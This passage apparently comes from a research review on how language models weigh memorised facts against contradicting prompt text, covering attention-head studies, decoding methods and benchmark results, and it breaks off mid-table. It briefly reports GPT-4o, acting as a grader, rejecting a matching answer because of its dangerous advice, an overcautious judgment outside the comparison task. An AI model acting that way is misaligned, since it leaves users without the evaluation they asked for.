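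Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied what such heads do when a persuasive text in the prompt leads a model to choose a wrong option. They traced much of the change in the model's answer to a few heads in the middle layers. In Llama 3, restoring one head's entire output from a run without the persuasive text raised the right option's probability by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only the head's attention weights raised that probability by 42 points. The head therefore mostly copies whichever option it attends to, and other components determine where it attends.

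Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, looked for the layer at which the answer letter becomes fixed. They gave Olmo 7B Instruct the same question twice, with the right answer under A in one prompt and under B in the other. They then copied the state at the last token from the second run into the first, one layer at a time. Copying from layer 24 onwards changed the answer from A to B. Copying from earlier layers left it at A, apart from a small effect in layers 22 and 23 on one test. A single attention head in layer 24 accounted for most of the change, and later layers mainly raised the probability of the chosen letter.

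When the options were labelled with unusual letters such as Q, Z, R and X, the model at first gave some probability to A, B, C and D, and switched to the letters in the prompt only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also the key layer when the researchers replaced the letters with numbers but kept the right answer in the same place. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 supplies the option's place in the list and layer 29 supplies its symbol, which fits the order that Wong and colleagues later reported.

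A model also has to learn to answer with letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave questions like "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with lettered colours as options, to versions of the base Olmo model saved during training. Accuracy rose from near chance to almost 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. A weak model may therefore pick the wrong letter because it can't handle the format, even when the answer is in the prompt.

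### Memory inside the choice

Choosing from a list usually requires memory too. To pick the fruit from "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen", the model needs to know that a peach is a fruit, which it learned in training rather than from the list. It adds this fact to the vector at "Peach", much as it adds "Canada" to the vector at Céline Dion's name.

Suppose the prompt is "Adele, Céline Dion, Shakira. Which of these singers is Canadian?" A filter head's query encodes the condition "is Canadian" and matches Dion's keys better than the other singers'. The head copies her name from the prompt, but her nationality comes from the model's memory. Likewise, Tulchinskii and colleagues show a head picking out Madonna as the singer who appeared in the film *A League of Their Own*, though the prompt contains no information about the cast.

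Sen Sharma and colleagues tested choices by nationality with lists such as "Ronaldinho, Brad Pitt, Jet Li, Ken Watanabe". Transferring the query worked in only 50% of cases, compared with 84% for professions. Putting "Recall the nationality of these people:" before the list raised the figure to 63%. The model answered 99% of the nationality questions correctly, so it had memorised the facts. Most likely, a person's nationality is often not yet prominent in the vector at the name when the heads compare it with the condition, and the added line helps make it more prominent. The researchers had also located these heads using questions about objects, so they may have missed others that matter for nationality.

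To study only how a model reads a list, researchers have to prevent it from answering from memory. In one of their tests, Wong and colleagues replaced statements such as "A banana is yellow" with "This object is white", because a model could answer the banana question without reading the statement.

When asked to choose Céline Dion's nationality from a list of countries, the model might recall "Canada" and then look for it in the list, or it might compare each listed country with what it has stored about her. The nationality experiments do not show which happens, because their questions were about which person came from a given country, not which country a given person came from. In either case, the model answers an ordinary multiple-choice question by using its memory to determine which of the listed options fits.

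Recalling an answer and choosing one from the list lead to different results when the remembered answer is missing from the list or when the task rules it out, for example when the model has to answer from the sentence about the Belgian plumber. If the options are only Switzerland, France and Belgium, a head's attention weights still add up to one, so even a weak match can get the largest weight. With scores of 1 for Switzerland and 0 for the other two, and again ignoring the rest of the prompt, Switzerland would get a weight of 0.58. Other heads can still carry "Canada" from the singer's name to the end of the prompt, which could produce an answer that isn't on the list.

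## Where inside the network do the remembered and supplied answers compete?

In the Belgian plumber example, some attention heads copy "Belgium" from the sentence, while others bring in "Canada" from the model's memory of Céline Dion. Both kinds add their output to the vector at the last position of the prompt.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) starts from the fact that these outputs add up to determine the logits, as in ordinary recall. If the copying heads add 3.0 to the logit of "Belgium" and memory adds 3.5 to that of "Canada", the model answers "Canada". In this simplest case, the model needs no separate component to select between the two answers.

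The same attention head can contribute both to recalling a fact and to answering from the prompt. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads in GPT-2 small that carry a country's name to the last position, where the model predicts its capital. Only one of them can turn some countries' names into their capitals by itself. The other is also active in tasks that depend only on the prompt.

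### Reading the answer layer by layer

A technique called the logit lens applies the model's output layer to the vector from each layer, as Geva and colleagues did with the vector at the position of a name. This gives the probabilities the model would produce if it stopped at that layer.

Fouilhé and colleagues applied it to their 31 models, which range from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, using false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". At each layer they computed

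gap = log P(context answer) − log P(memory answer)

from the first token of each city's name. A positive gap means that the layer's vector favours London, and a negative one that it favours Warsaw. They averaged the gap over 500 prompts in each of four conditions, which varied whether the statement was negated ("is not London") and whether unrelated text came between it and the question. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

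The model may settle on an answer earlier than the logit lens shows. The lens reads a middle layer as if it represented words in the same way as the last one, so it can miss an answer that an earlier layer holds in a different form. In Wong and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, trained probes found the winning option in the middle layers, well before its letter became readable. Averaging across prompts can also hide early preferences if the model leans towards memory on some prompts and towards the text on others. The lens was also applied only at the last position, so it doesn't show what happens earlier in the prompt, at "Poland" or "London".

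### Heads that favour memory or the text

Yu and colleagues examined all 384 attention heads of Pythia-1.4B to find which components cause the preference. They calculated how much each head added to the logit of the memorised capital and to the logit of the false capital given in the text. They used 200 prompts, half of which the model answered from memory and half from the text. They called a head in layer 15 a memory head because it consistently favoured the memorised capital, and a head in layer 19 an in-context head because it favoured the capital in the text.

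They then multiplied the information that the memory head copies by −0.7. Over nearly 63,000 prompts, this raised the share of answers taken from the text from 26% to 86% and cut the share from memory from 43% to 4%. The negative factor reverses the head's effect, so the head makes the memorised capital less likely. The experiment therefore shows that one head can change the answer, but not that the memorised answer normally depends on that head alone.

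Getting the model to answer from memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. Yu and colleagues suggest that adjusting attention may not be enough, because the feed-forward sublayers also store facts.

The memory head is also fairly specialised. The words it promotes most strongly are largely geographical. On a broader set of facts, such as which company developed a computer chip, the same adjustment reduced both memorised answers and answers from the text, and the model gave more invalid replies. The head probably supplies place names rather than controlling a general preference for memory.

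Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found a more serious problem. The same head can favour the remembered answer in some prompts and the context answer in others. They removed heads one at a time from a 2-billion-parameter Google Gemma model by setting each head's output to zero. One set of prompts contradicted the model's memory with a single false sentence, and another did so with a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. The table shows how removing each of four heads changed the probability of the context answer, in percentage points.

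| Head | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +18 | +4 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +16 | +8 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +13 | −17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +11 | −13 |

After one false sentence, removing any of these four heads made the context answer more likely, so all four had been lowering its probability. After a paragraph, two of them had been raising it.

Removing more of the helpful heads at once can also be less effective. With a false paragraph in the prompt, the memorised answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the best head raised this to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24, but removing the best ten raised it to only 0.14. Li and colleagues attribute this to the way a head's role depends on the input it receives from earlier layers, because removing an earlier head changes that input. Adjusting one head is therefore an unreliable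 way to make a model follow its memory or the text.

They also show mathematically that one head can do both jobs. In their simplified two-layer network, a head at the last position attends both to the name and to the answer in the text. It gives the memorised answer if

e^(score of the name) × strength of the stored fact > e^(score of the text's answer) × strength of copying

and the text's answer if the inequality is reversed. The exponentials come from softmax. Suppose "Dion" has a score of 1 and a fact strength of 2, while "Belgium" has a score of 2 and a copying strength of 1. Memory then gets 5.4 and the text 7.4, so the head favours Belgium. If the score of "Belgium" falls to 1.5, the text gets only 4.5 and the head favours Canada. The proof doesn't establish that heads in real models work this way, but it shows how a small change in attention can reverse the answer.

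### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to address these problems. It first uses four examples to select about five heads whose adjustment helps, or at least does no harm, under every type of conflict. It then runs the model on the prompt and saves the outputs of those heads. In a second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to the same heads. Because the saved outputs come from an unmodified run, changing one head can't distort the correction applied to another.

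Averaged over six kinds of fact, the Gemma model gave the true answer 11.3% of the time after one false sentence and 0.2% after a false paragraph. JuICE raised these figures to 75.3% and 73.4%. A version that ran the model only once reached 59.4% and 52.7%, so the second run improves accuracy. JuICE also helped on five tests where the model should follow the prompt, raising Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%.

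These are large effects, and heads chosen using questions about capitals also worked for questions about companies, books and sports. But the user has to decide beforehand whether the model should answer from memory or from the text, because the method can't show which is right.

### Why copying is easier to induce than recall

In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) intervened at particular words in the prompt. They used a steering vector rather than activation patching, adding a fixed direction to the model's internal state to push it towards one kind of behaviour.

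To find the direction, they built 7,642 examples covering 27 kinds of fact. Each example has two short contexts that mention the same false answer. For Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, one context places it in the Americas. The other mentions the Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. A model would normally copy the false answer from the relevant context and ignore it in the irrelevant one. At a chosen layer and word, the researchers computed

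new vector = old vector + α × (average for irrelevant contexts − average for relevant contexts)

A positive α pushes the model towards recall, and a negative α towards copying.

They tested this on two sets of factual questions, PopQA and EntityQuestions. To restore recall, they started from a confident false statement that the model would normally copy. To induce copying, they started from a vague mention of the false answer that the model would normally ignore, such as a remark that official logs include it. The table gives the best PopQA results for prompts with the question first, when they changed the vector at the false answer. Some values differ between the paper's text and its figure, and the table uses those from the figure.

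| Model | Memorised answers with α = 30 | Copied answers with α = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 66% | 34% |
| T5Gemma-2B | 74% | 46% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 25% | 15% |

Farahani and colleagues call copying easier because it takes a smaller and less precise push, although the success rates are higher for recall. An α of −3 was enough for copying, worked at the subject, the false answer or the last token, and hardly affected fluency. Restoring recall took an α of 30, worked only at the false answer, and made the text much less fluent.

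The tenfold difference in α may exaggerate the contrast. Recall responded best to changes in the early and middle layers, and copying to those in the middle and later ones. The steering vector differs between layers and may be longer in later ones, so the same α does not always produce the same size of change. The prompt also told the models to copy the answer from the context if it was there, which could make copying easier to induce. The finding about position is stronger evidence of a real asymmetry.

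Farahani and colleagues also measured attention in Gemma2-2B, using 1,434 PopQA questions with one-word answers. When they pushed the model towards recall at the false answer's position, later layers attended less to that answer and more to the subject, and the memorised answer became the likelier one. This fits the idea that the two answers compete for attention before they compete in the logits. Pushing at the subject or the last token reduced copying but didn't restore the memorised answer. They argue that the model is already relying on the context by the last token.

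The late separation in the logit lens would then be the result of an earlier process. But all three models are small, and the effects were weakest in the smallest, so larger models may behave differently.

### Shifting the balance while decoding

It is also possible to favour one source without touching the network's internal states. Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Trusting Your Evidence*, runs the model with and without the context and compares the logits:

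adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

If α is zero, this is ordinary decoding. A larger α gives more weight to words that the context has made more likely. The next table applies the formula to the Belgian plumber, with invented logits and α = 1.

| Answer | Logit without the sentence | Logit with the sentence | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
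|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| Belgium | 1.0 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Switzerland | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The sentence raises the logit of "Belgium" by 2.5 and lowers that of "Canada", but "Canada" still has the higher logit. Context-aware decoding applies both changes a second time, which gives "Belgium" the higher logit. Any α above about 0.14 would be enough to put "Belgium" ahead.

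Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, a set of questions with passages in which the right answer has been replaced with a wrong one. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% of the time with the method at α = 1.

The method amplifies any context, whether true or false. CK-PLUG, which *Parameters vs. Context* (2025) introduces, can shift the balance in either direction. It intervenes only where the context makes the model less certain about the next token, which it treats as a sign of conflict. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out. In the example above, the sentence about Belgium raises the entropy from 0.64 to 1.28 bits, so CK-PLUG would step in. It then scores each likely word as

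score = α × log P(without context) + (1 − α) × log [P(with context) ÷ P(without context)]

The ranking of words depends only on memory when α is 1, and only on the change caused by the context when α is 0. At 0.5, the terms for the run without context cancel, leaving half of log P(with context), so the words rank as they do in ordinary decoding.

On questions with false passages, raising CK-PLUG's α from 0 to 1 increased the share of memorised answers in Llama 3 8B from 9.9% to 71.9%, counting only answers that matched either the model's memory or the passage. At α = 0.5 the share was 42.1%, close to the 43.5% of ordinary decoding. The share stayed well below 100% even at α = 1, probably in part because a false passage can make the model more certain, in which case CK-PLUG does not adjust the answer.

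### Newer methods and their limits

Context-aware decoding can also turn a right answer into a wrong one when memory and text agree. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) gives the example of a question about who played Dumbledore after the first actor died. The model had the correct answer, Michael Gambon, in memory, and the passage confirmed it, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) attributes such errors to the way the method rewards words that are unlikely without the passage. An answer already in the model's memory therefore gains little.

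Several methods from 2026 therefore compare the runs with and without context only in some cases. Tao and Agrawal keep the answer from the run without context if that run is confident and the context barely changes the probabilities. Otherwise they use the run with context, unless it is uncertain, in which case they compare the two. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (2026) first predicts whether the context conflicts with the model's memory, and uses ordinary decoding if it doesn't.

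Removing the passage usually also means rewording the instruction to use it, so Lee and colleagues change the method's comparison to separate the two effects. One comparison run has an instruction to ignore the passage, and another has an unrelated passage. Across six models, this improved scores by 7.2 points on passages that contradict memory and by 0.8 points on ordinary ones. Context-aware decoding gained 7.8 points on the contradicting passages but lost 2.1 on the ordinary ones.

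A model should answer from memory when the supplied text is wrong and its memory is right. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this case by giving four models false text about facts they had memorised. Ordinary decoding produced the right answer 1 to 5% of the time, and context-aware decoding less than 1%. When the text supported Lyon as the capital of France, both methods gave Lyon, although the same models answered Paris without the text.

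At every token, Jiang and colleagues compare the model's highest probability with the context and without it. If the model is more confident without the context, their method moves the answer towards memory, and otherwise towards the context. This clearly raised the share of right answers but still left it at between 16 and 33%, since confidence is only a rough guide to truth.

### From a contradicting sentence to a list

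Nearly all these experiments test memory against a sentence or passage that supports another answer. A list such as "Switzerland, France, Belgium" contains no claim about Céline Dion, so applying the results to lists is an inference. Signals should still add in the logits, because the network computes every answer that way. It is less clear that the same heads are involved. Filter heads also depend on stored knowledge, so weakening memory could also impair the model's choice from the list.

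The closest test to a supplied list of answers is FaithEval, one of Lee and colleagues' benchmarks, which pairs each multiple-choice question with a passage supporting a false option. Context-aware decoding raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 63.6% to 73.7%. But the passage is what conflicts with the model's memory, and the options only limit which answers the model can give.

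Context-aware decoding can make a model more likely to choose a listed option without changing how it ranks those options. Suppose listing Switzerland, France and Belgium raises the logit of each by 2.0 and leaves "Canada" unchanged. With the list as the context and α = 1, the formula would raise each of the three by another 2.0. If memory links the singer most strongly to Switzerland, because of Eurovision, Switzerland would still rank first among the three.

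## What makes a model follow its memory when the text contradicts it?

A model tends to answer from memory when the fact appeared often in its training data, and to follow the text when a coherent passage supports a different answer. Both tendencies have exceptions, and the wording of the question or an explicit instruction can outweigh them.

### The world-capitals test

Yu and colleagues tested whether a model answers from memory or repeats a false sentence in its prompt. A typical prompt is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". They paired each of 248 countries and territories with the capitals of all the others, let the model write a full sentence, and checked whether that sentence contained the real capital or the false one.

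They ran the test mainly on Pythia models, whose training text is public, so they could count how often each country and city appears in it. Pythia-1.4B gave more memory answers for countries that the training text mentions often. It was also less likely to adopt a false capital that is common in that text, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir in Micronesia. One possible reason is that the model firmly links Beijing with China, so the false sentence conflicts with two memorised facts instead of one. Memory answers became more frequent as model size increased, up to 2.8 billion parameters, first for the most common countries and then for rarer ones.

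### The same test on 31 models

In September 2026, Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the test on 31 open models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five other kinds of fact. The table shows the share of memory answers, averaged over the models, and its correlation with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean larger models always give more memory answers, and 0 would mean no such trend.

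| Kind of fact | Prompts | Memory answers | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official language of a country | 193 | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital of a country | 47,299 | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 532 | 22% | 0.80 |
| Author of a book | 500 | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 500 | 7% | 0.77 |
| Founder of a company | 203 | 7% | 0.81 |
| All six | | 24% | 0.53 |

Some of the shares are low because the model did not know the fact, as with the smaller models that could not name the books' authors even when given no false statement. Across all six kinds of fact, recall without a false statement rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and reached 78% in Ministral-3.

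Part of the correlation with size therefore probably arises because larger models have memorised more of the facts, not because they favour memory over the text more strongly. The correlation is weakest for languages and capitals, which most of the models have memorised, and strong for authors and founders, which small models mostly haven't.

Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, removed this problem by testing each model only on facts that it answered correctly when given no false statement. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models still followed false statements less often, so size seems to matter even when the model knows the fact. But instruction-tuned Qwen3 models of every size mostly followed the false statements. Larger models in the same family also sometimes follow false text more often than smaller ones. In one of Fouilhé and colleagues' tests,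 Pythia-2.8B preferred the false capital in 29% of prompts, compared with 54% for Pythia-6.9B and 51% for Pythia-12B.

The effect of frequency also held clearly in only 17 of the 31 models, which answered from memory more often for common countries. Most of the newer models' training data is private, so Fouilhé and colleagues used a general collection of web pages, Wikipedia and news to estimate how common each country is. For Pythia-12B, the share of answers from memory rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 75% for the most common tenth. For Qwen3-32B, the largest model in the test, the share was 11% for the rarest tenth and 9% for the most common tenth.

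Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations. Qwen3 models may have learned even rare countries well, because they trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. Or the general word counts may be a poor guide to what Qwen3 saw in training. A simpler possible explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave memory answers to only about 1% of these prompts, too few for frequency to make much difference. But its base version gave them to about 28% and showed no frequency effect either.

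Post-training turns a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant or a reasoning model. It can make a model follow its memory more or less often, depending on how the developer does it. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share of memory answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and by 5.0 in the reasoning version of Ministral-3, but raised it by 20.9 in the Instruct version. On book authors, it lowered the share by 60 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and raised it by 62 in the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size. Du and colleagues found that instruction tuning usually made models less willing to accept false statements, though Qwen3-8B was an exception.

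### Wording and surrounding text

Fouilhé and colleagues produced the 95-point shift in Qwen3-14B by rewording the question. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B preferred the memorised capital after the same false statement.

| Words after "The capital of Poland is London." | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:" | 0% | 2% |
| "Of course, the capital of Poland is" | 95% | 95% |

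With the plain continuation "The capital of Poland is", Qwen3-14B preferred the memorised capital 71% of the time. The model has clearly memorised the capitals, and the question-and-answer layout keeps it from using them. This may be because the layout resembles a reading exercise, in which the answer comes from the passage, while "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows. That explanation is a guess, because Fouilhé and colleagues did not establish which features of the wording cause the shift. In the GPT-2 models, the same changes in wording changed the share of memorised answers by only 7 to 16 points.

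Models also follow the text more often when it supports the false answer with a longer passage. Replacing the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens raised the share of answers that followed the text in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. In the base version of Qwen3-8B, the share rose from 39% to 97%.

Some of the effect of supporting passages might come from length alone, so the researchers also put 128 tokens of irrelevant text about plant cells between the false sentence and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%, about as much as a supporting passage would be expected to. In other families it often lowered the share, by as much as 39 points in one Ministral-3 model, so length can't explain the effect of supporting passages in those models.

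Moving the plant text to the beginning, so that the false sentence came directly before the question, cut Pythia-2.8B's share of context answers from 93% to 41%. The share should have risen if models simply copied the most recent relevant statement. More predictably, stating the falsehood twice brought every Pythia model's share of context answers to between 85% and 97%.

A model that usually gives the answer in the text hasn't necessarily understood the text. With sentences like "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the city in the sentence 97% of the time, slightly more often than without the "not". It was apparently just repeating the city. In Pythia-12B, adding "not" lowered the share from 51% to 9%.

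Du and colleagues compared 19 ways of expressing a false belief across 16 models. Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" were among the most persuasive, along with formal language, appeals to authority and sentences addressed to a child. Models were less likely to accept the false claim when it was worded as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" or included "might". Some of these differences arise more because models understood the sentence correctly than because they resisted persuasion. For example, one of the least persuasive forms, "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France", doesn't claim that London is the capital.

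### Chat models and reasoning

Fouilhé and colleagues gave all 31 models raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks a user's message for a chat model. They also limited free answers to ten tokens, which left no room to reason first. This made the models comparable, but it doesn't show how assistants behave in normal use. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helps models recall facts, so it could well make them more likely to follow their memory over the text. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps recall partly because the model often writes down related facts before it answers.

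Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five chat models on 450 questions, many about films and books. The table gives the share of replies that adopted a false answer from the prompt. In the first column, a sentence stating the false answer came before the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question, and the user then wrote "New source disagrees", followed by the false sentence and the question again. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the models were told to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

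| Model | False sentence first | After the model's own answer | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |

Without an instruction, these models mostly followed the text. They answered only 40 to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so in many cases they had no correct memory to override. But Claude and GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer almost 99% of the time even for the best-known third of the subjects, where their memory should be strongest.

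Memory had more influence once the model had given its own answer. Claude then adopted the false answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects but only 72% of the best known. The figures for Llama were 85% and 54%. This matches the frequency effect in the older models. Jeripity Venkata attributes the change to the model's earlier commitment, but the phrase "New source disagrees" also points out the conflict, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. DeepSeek's low figure in that column is partly due to hedged replies, which made up about a quarter of its answers.

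The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. When it limited the models to the document, all five gave the document's false answer almost every time. The three commercial models could answer most questions from either memory or the document, and the instruction largely determined which they used.

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model more faithful to a text. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones and asked the same questions about both versions. All nine models they tested did worse on the invented versions. GPT-OSS-20B's score fell by 3.1 points with low reasoning effort and 4.4 with high.

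Yet only 1 to 3% of the wrong answers to their reasoning questions repeated the real-world fact, so a model can do worse on unfamiliar content without answering from memory. This figure may not apply to texts about real people, because an invented name is less likely to prompt the model to recall the original fact. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced only about half of the details, which left real names next to false claims.

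### Which source should win?

Keeping to memory is right for some contradictions and wrong for others. A model that answers "Warsaw" after reading that London is the capital of Poland has resisted a false statement, which is useful if someone planted it to mislead the model. But if a model learned in training that Argentina's men are the football world champions, and the prompt includes a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final, the model should follow the report.

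In *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues tested this dependence on the task by using the same conflicts in five kinds of task:

- copy the sentence in a passage that answers the question;
- answer from the passage alone;
- ignore the passage and answer from memory;
- give both the passage's answer and the memory answer;
- report both answers when two passages disagree.

The researchers started with questions that have at least two answers supported by real sources. One asks for the most common occupation in the village of Kodimunai, where one passage supports fishing and another supports fields such as IT and medicine. They determined which answer each model gave from memory and used a passage supporting the other answer as a plausible contradiction. They also had GPT-4o write implausible contradictions. If a model answered that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, for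 instance, the implausible passage might attribute them to a dance party. The researchers added explanations to some of the plausible passages. Except in the copying task, the models chose from four listed answers.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B, one of the six models, on the two tasks that call for a single source.

| Passage in the prompt | Answer from the passage | Answer from memory |
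|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the model's memory | 87.4% | 76.7% |
| Plausible contradiction | 70.2% | 25.7% |
| Plausible contradiction with an explanation | 85.5% | 4.1% |
| Implausible contradiction | 41.6% | 48.4% |

Adding an explanation made the model follow the passage more in both tasks. Its accuracy rose by 15 points when it had to use the passage, but it got almost no answers right when it had to use its memory. The model followed the passage less when the passage was implausible. Contradictions made little difference to the copying task, which needs no knowledge of the subject.

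GPT-5.2 had the same difficulty. When told to answer from memory, it scored 89.2% if the passage agreed with its memory, 33.7% if the passage contradicted it plausibly and 71.8% if the contradiction was implausible. These scores measure whether a model can use the source it was told to use. They are weak evidence of whether its answers are true, because both answers to the original questions have real support.

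The result for GPT-5.2 seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's finding that GPT-5.5 adopted only 6% of false answers when told to use its own knowledge. GPT-5.5 is newer, but its task was also easier. It had to disregard a single false sentence after a warning about errors, while GPT-5.2 had to disregard a real passage supporting a defensible answer. An instruction to rely on memory probably protects less against a convincing document than against an unsupported claim.

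Sun and colleagues also give an example of a model using its memory in a task that should depend on the text. They had GPT-4o judge whether free-text answers matched a reference answer. One question asked whether people can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The answer being judged agreed, but it repeated the passage's advice to use sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous. This was an error because the task was only to compare answers, though the objection would be sensible in a conversation with a patient.

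The right choice depends not only on the task but also on how reliable the text is and whether the fact could have changed. If a reliable news report announced that Céline Dion had just become a Belgian citizen, the model should answer "Belgium" even to a question about the singer, although its memory was correct when its training ended. A bare contradiction, like the sentence about the Belgian plumber, gives the model little information about either the text's reliability or whether the fact has changed.

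Models may be especially likely to resist text that updates a fact they have memorised. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models resist contradicting text most consistently on facts that change over time or are in dispute, and that whether a fact is of this kind predicts resistance better than its popularity does. These are often the facts for which current information matters most. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect when he measured changeability by the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But most of his questions concerned fixed facts, such as who directed a film, so both results may be right.

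A model can also be confidently out of date when it is given no new text. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* describes a *Wired* test in which ChatGPT denied that the United States had captured Venezuela's president Nicolás Maduro, hours after it happened. The model's training data ended in September 2024. ChatGPT failed to look for current information, so its memory didn't override a supplied report, but the test shows the kind of outdated memory that such a report would have to correct.

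Developers can reduce the ambiguity by specifying which source the model should follow. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional. It recommends telling the model that the supplied context is the only source of truth for the session.

Such an instruction is less useful when a question requires both the text and memory. If the prompt describes the plumber as a citizen of Belgium and asks for the capital of her country, the model has to take "Belgium" from the text and "Brussels" from memory. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found that models generally struggled to combine the two and often used memory alone, which here would produce "Ottawa". Simple fine-tuning did not reliably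 fix this, because it often damaged the models' stored knowledge.

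## When does a famous name bring in facts the text does not give?

A model asked to describe the person in a short text can add facts it has memorised about a celebrity. Some older open models did this when the text contradicted those facts. In October 2026, researchers found no case of this in three commercial models, but one of the three often added memorised facts that the text neither confirmed nor contradicted.

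### George Washington in India

In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025), Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues gave 14 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, statements that put well-known people in the wrong country. The test had 1,404 such items in each of 13 languages. They instructed the models to answer from the given statement, but when told that George Washington lives in India, Llama-3-70B replied that this was incorrect and that he had lived in the United States.

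Error rates were higher in English, French, Swahili and Turkish, all written in the Latin alphabet. The models had done well in these languages when asked for facts without misleading text. Aggarwal and colleagues see a trade-off, in which better recall makes a model less likely to accept a false premise. That fits the frequency effect in the older Pythia models, but a comparison between languages is weak evidence for the trade-off. For instance, developers may have trained the models to correct users' mistakes mostly in English.

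Another of their tests used ordinary names. In the text, Li Wei lived in Russia and Sergey lived in China, and the question was who lives in Russia. Mistral-7B answered that neither did, because Li Wei is a Chinese name. The model was using an association with the name, since there was no particular Li Wei to remember. An experiment on famous people therefore has to separate knowledge of the person from associations with the name.

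Memory also interfered with the grading. When the researchers tried Llama-3-70B as a grader, it rejected the answer that Catherine the Great lives in India, although that was the reference answer. They used Qwen-2.5-72B to grade the main results. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates describe models from that period.

### One text under five names

Wang and Song designed their study to isolate what a model has memorised about a person. They took the 1,000 biographies with the most views on English Wikipedia in the year to October 2026 and removed five that were not about individuals, such as a dynasty and a duo. Most of the remaining 995 people work in film and television, sport, music or politics. Wang and Song matched each famous name with up to four control names, none belonging to a notable person, and put all of them into identical texts.

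The texts come in four kinds:

- an explicit contradiction, in which the person is, for example, a 58-year-old plumber living in Winnipeg;
- an implied contradiction, in which the person was born in 1968, repairs pipes and installs boilers;
- a silent text, in which the person has joined a community choir and practises every evening;
- a consistent text, which states the famous person's real attributes.

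For each text, the model chose an occupation from 16 categories, a country of residence from six, an age bracket from five and a gender from four. Every list also contained "cannot_determine". The model had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied.

The main test used 19,604 prompts, and the whole study used 121,594 for each of the three models: Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna. When given only the names, the models recognised between 93% and 99% of the public figures, so they had plenty of memorised facts that could have affected the labels.

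### Contradicting texts and silent ones

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the remembered label when the text used the famous name than when the same text used an unrelated invented name.

| Text and attribute | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
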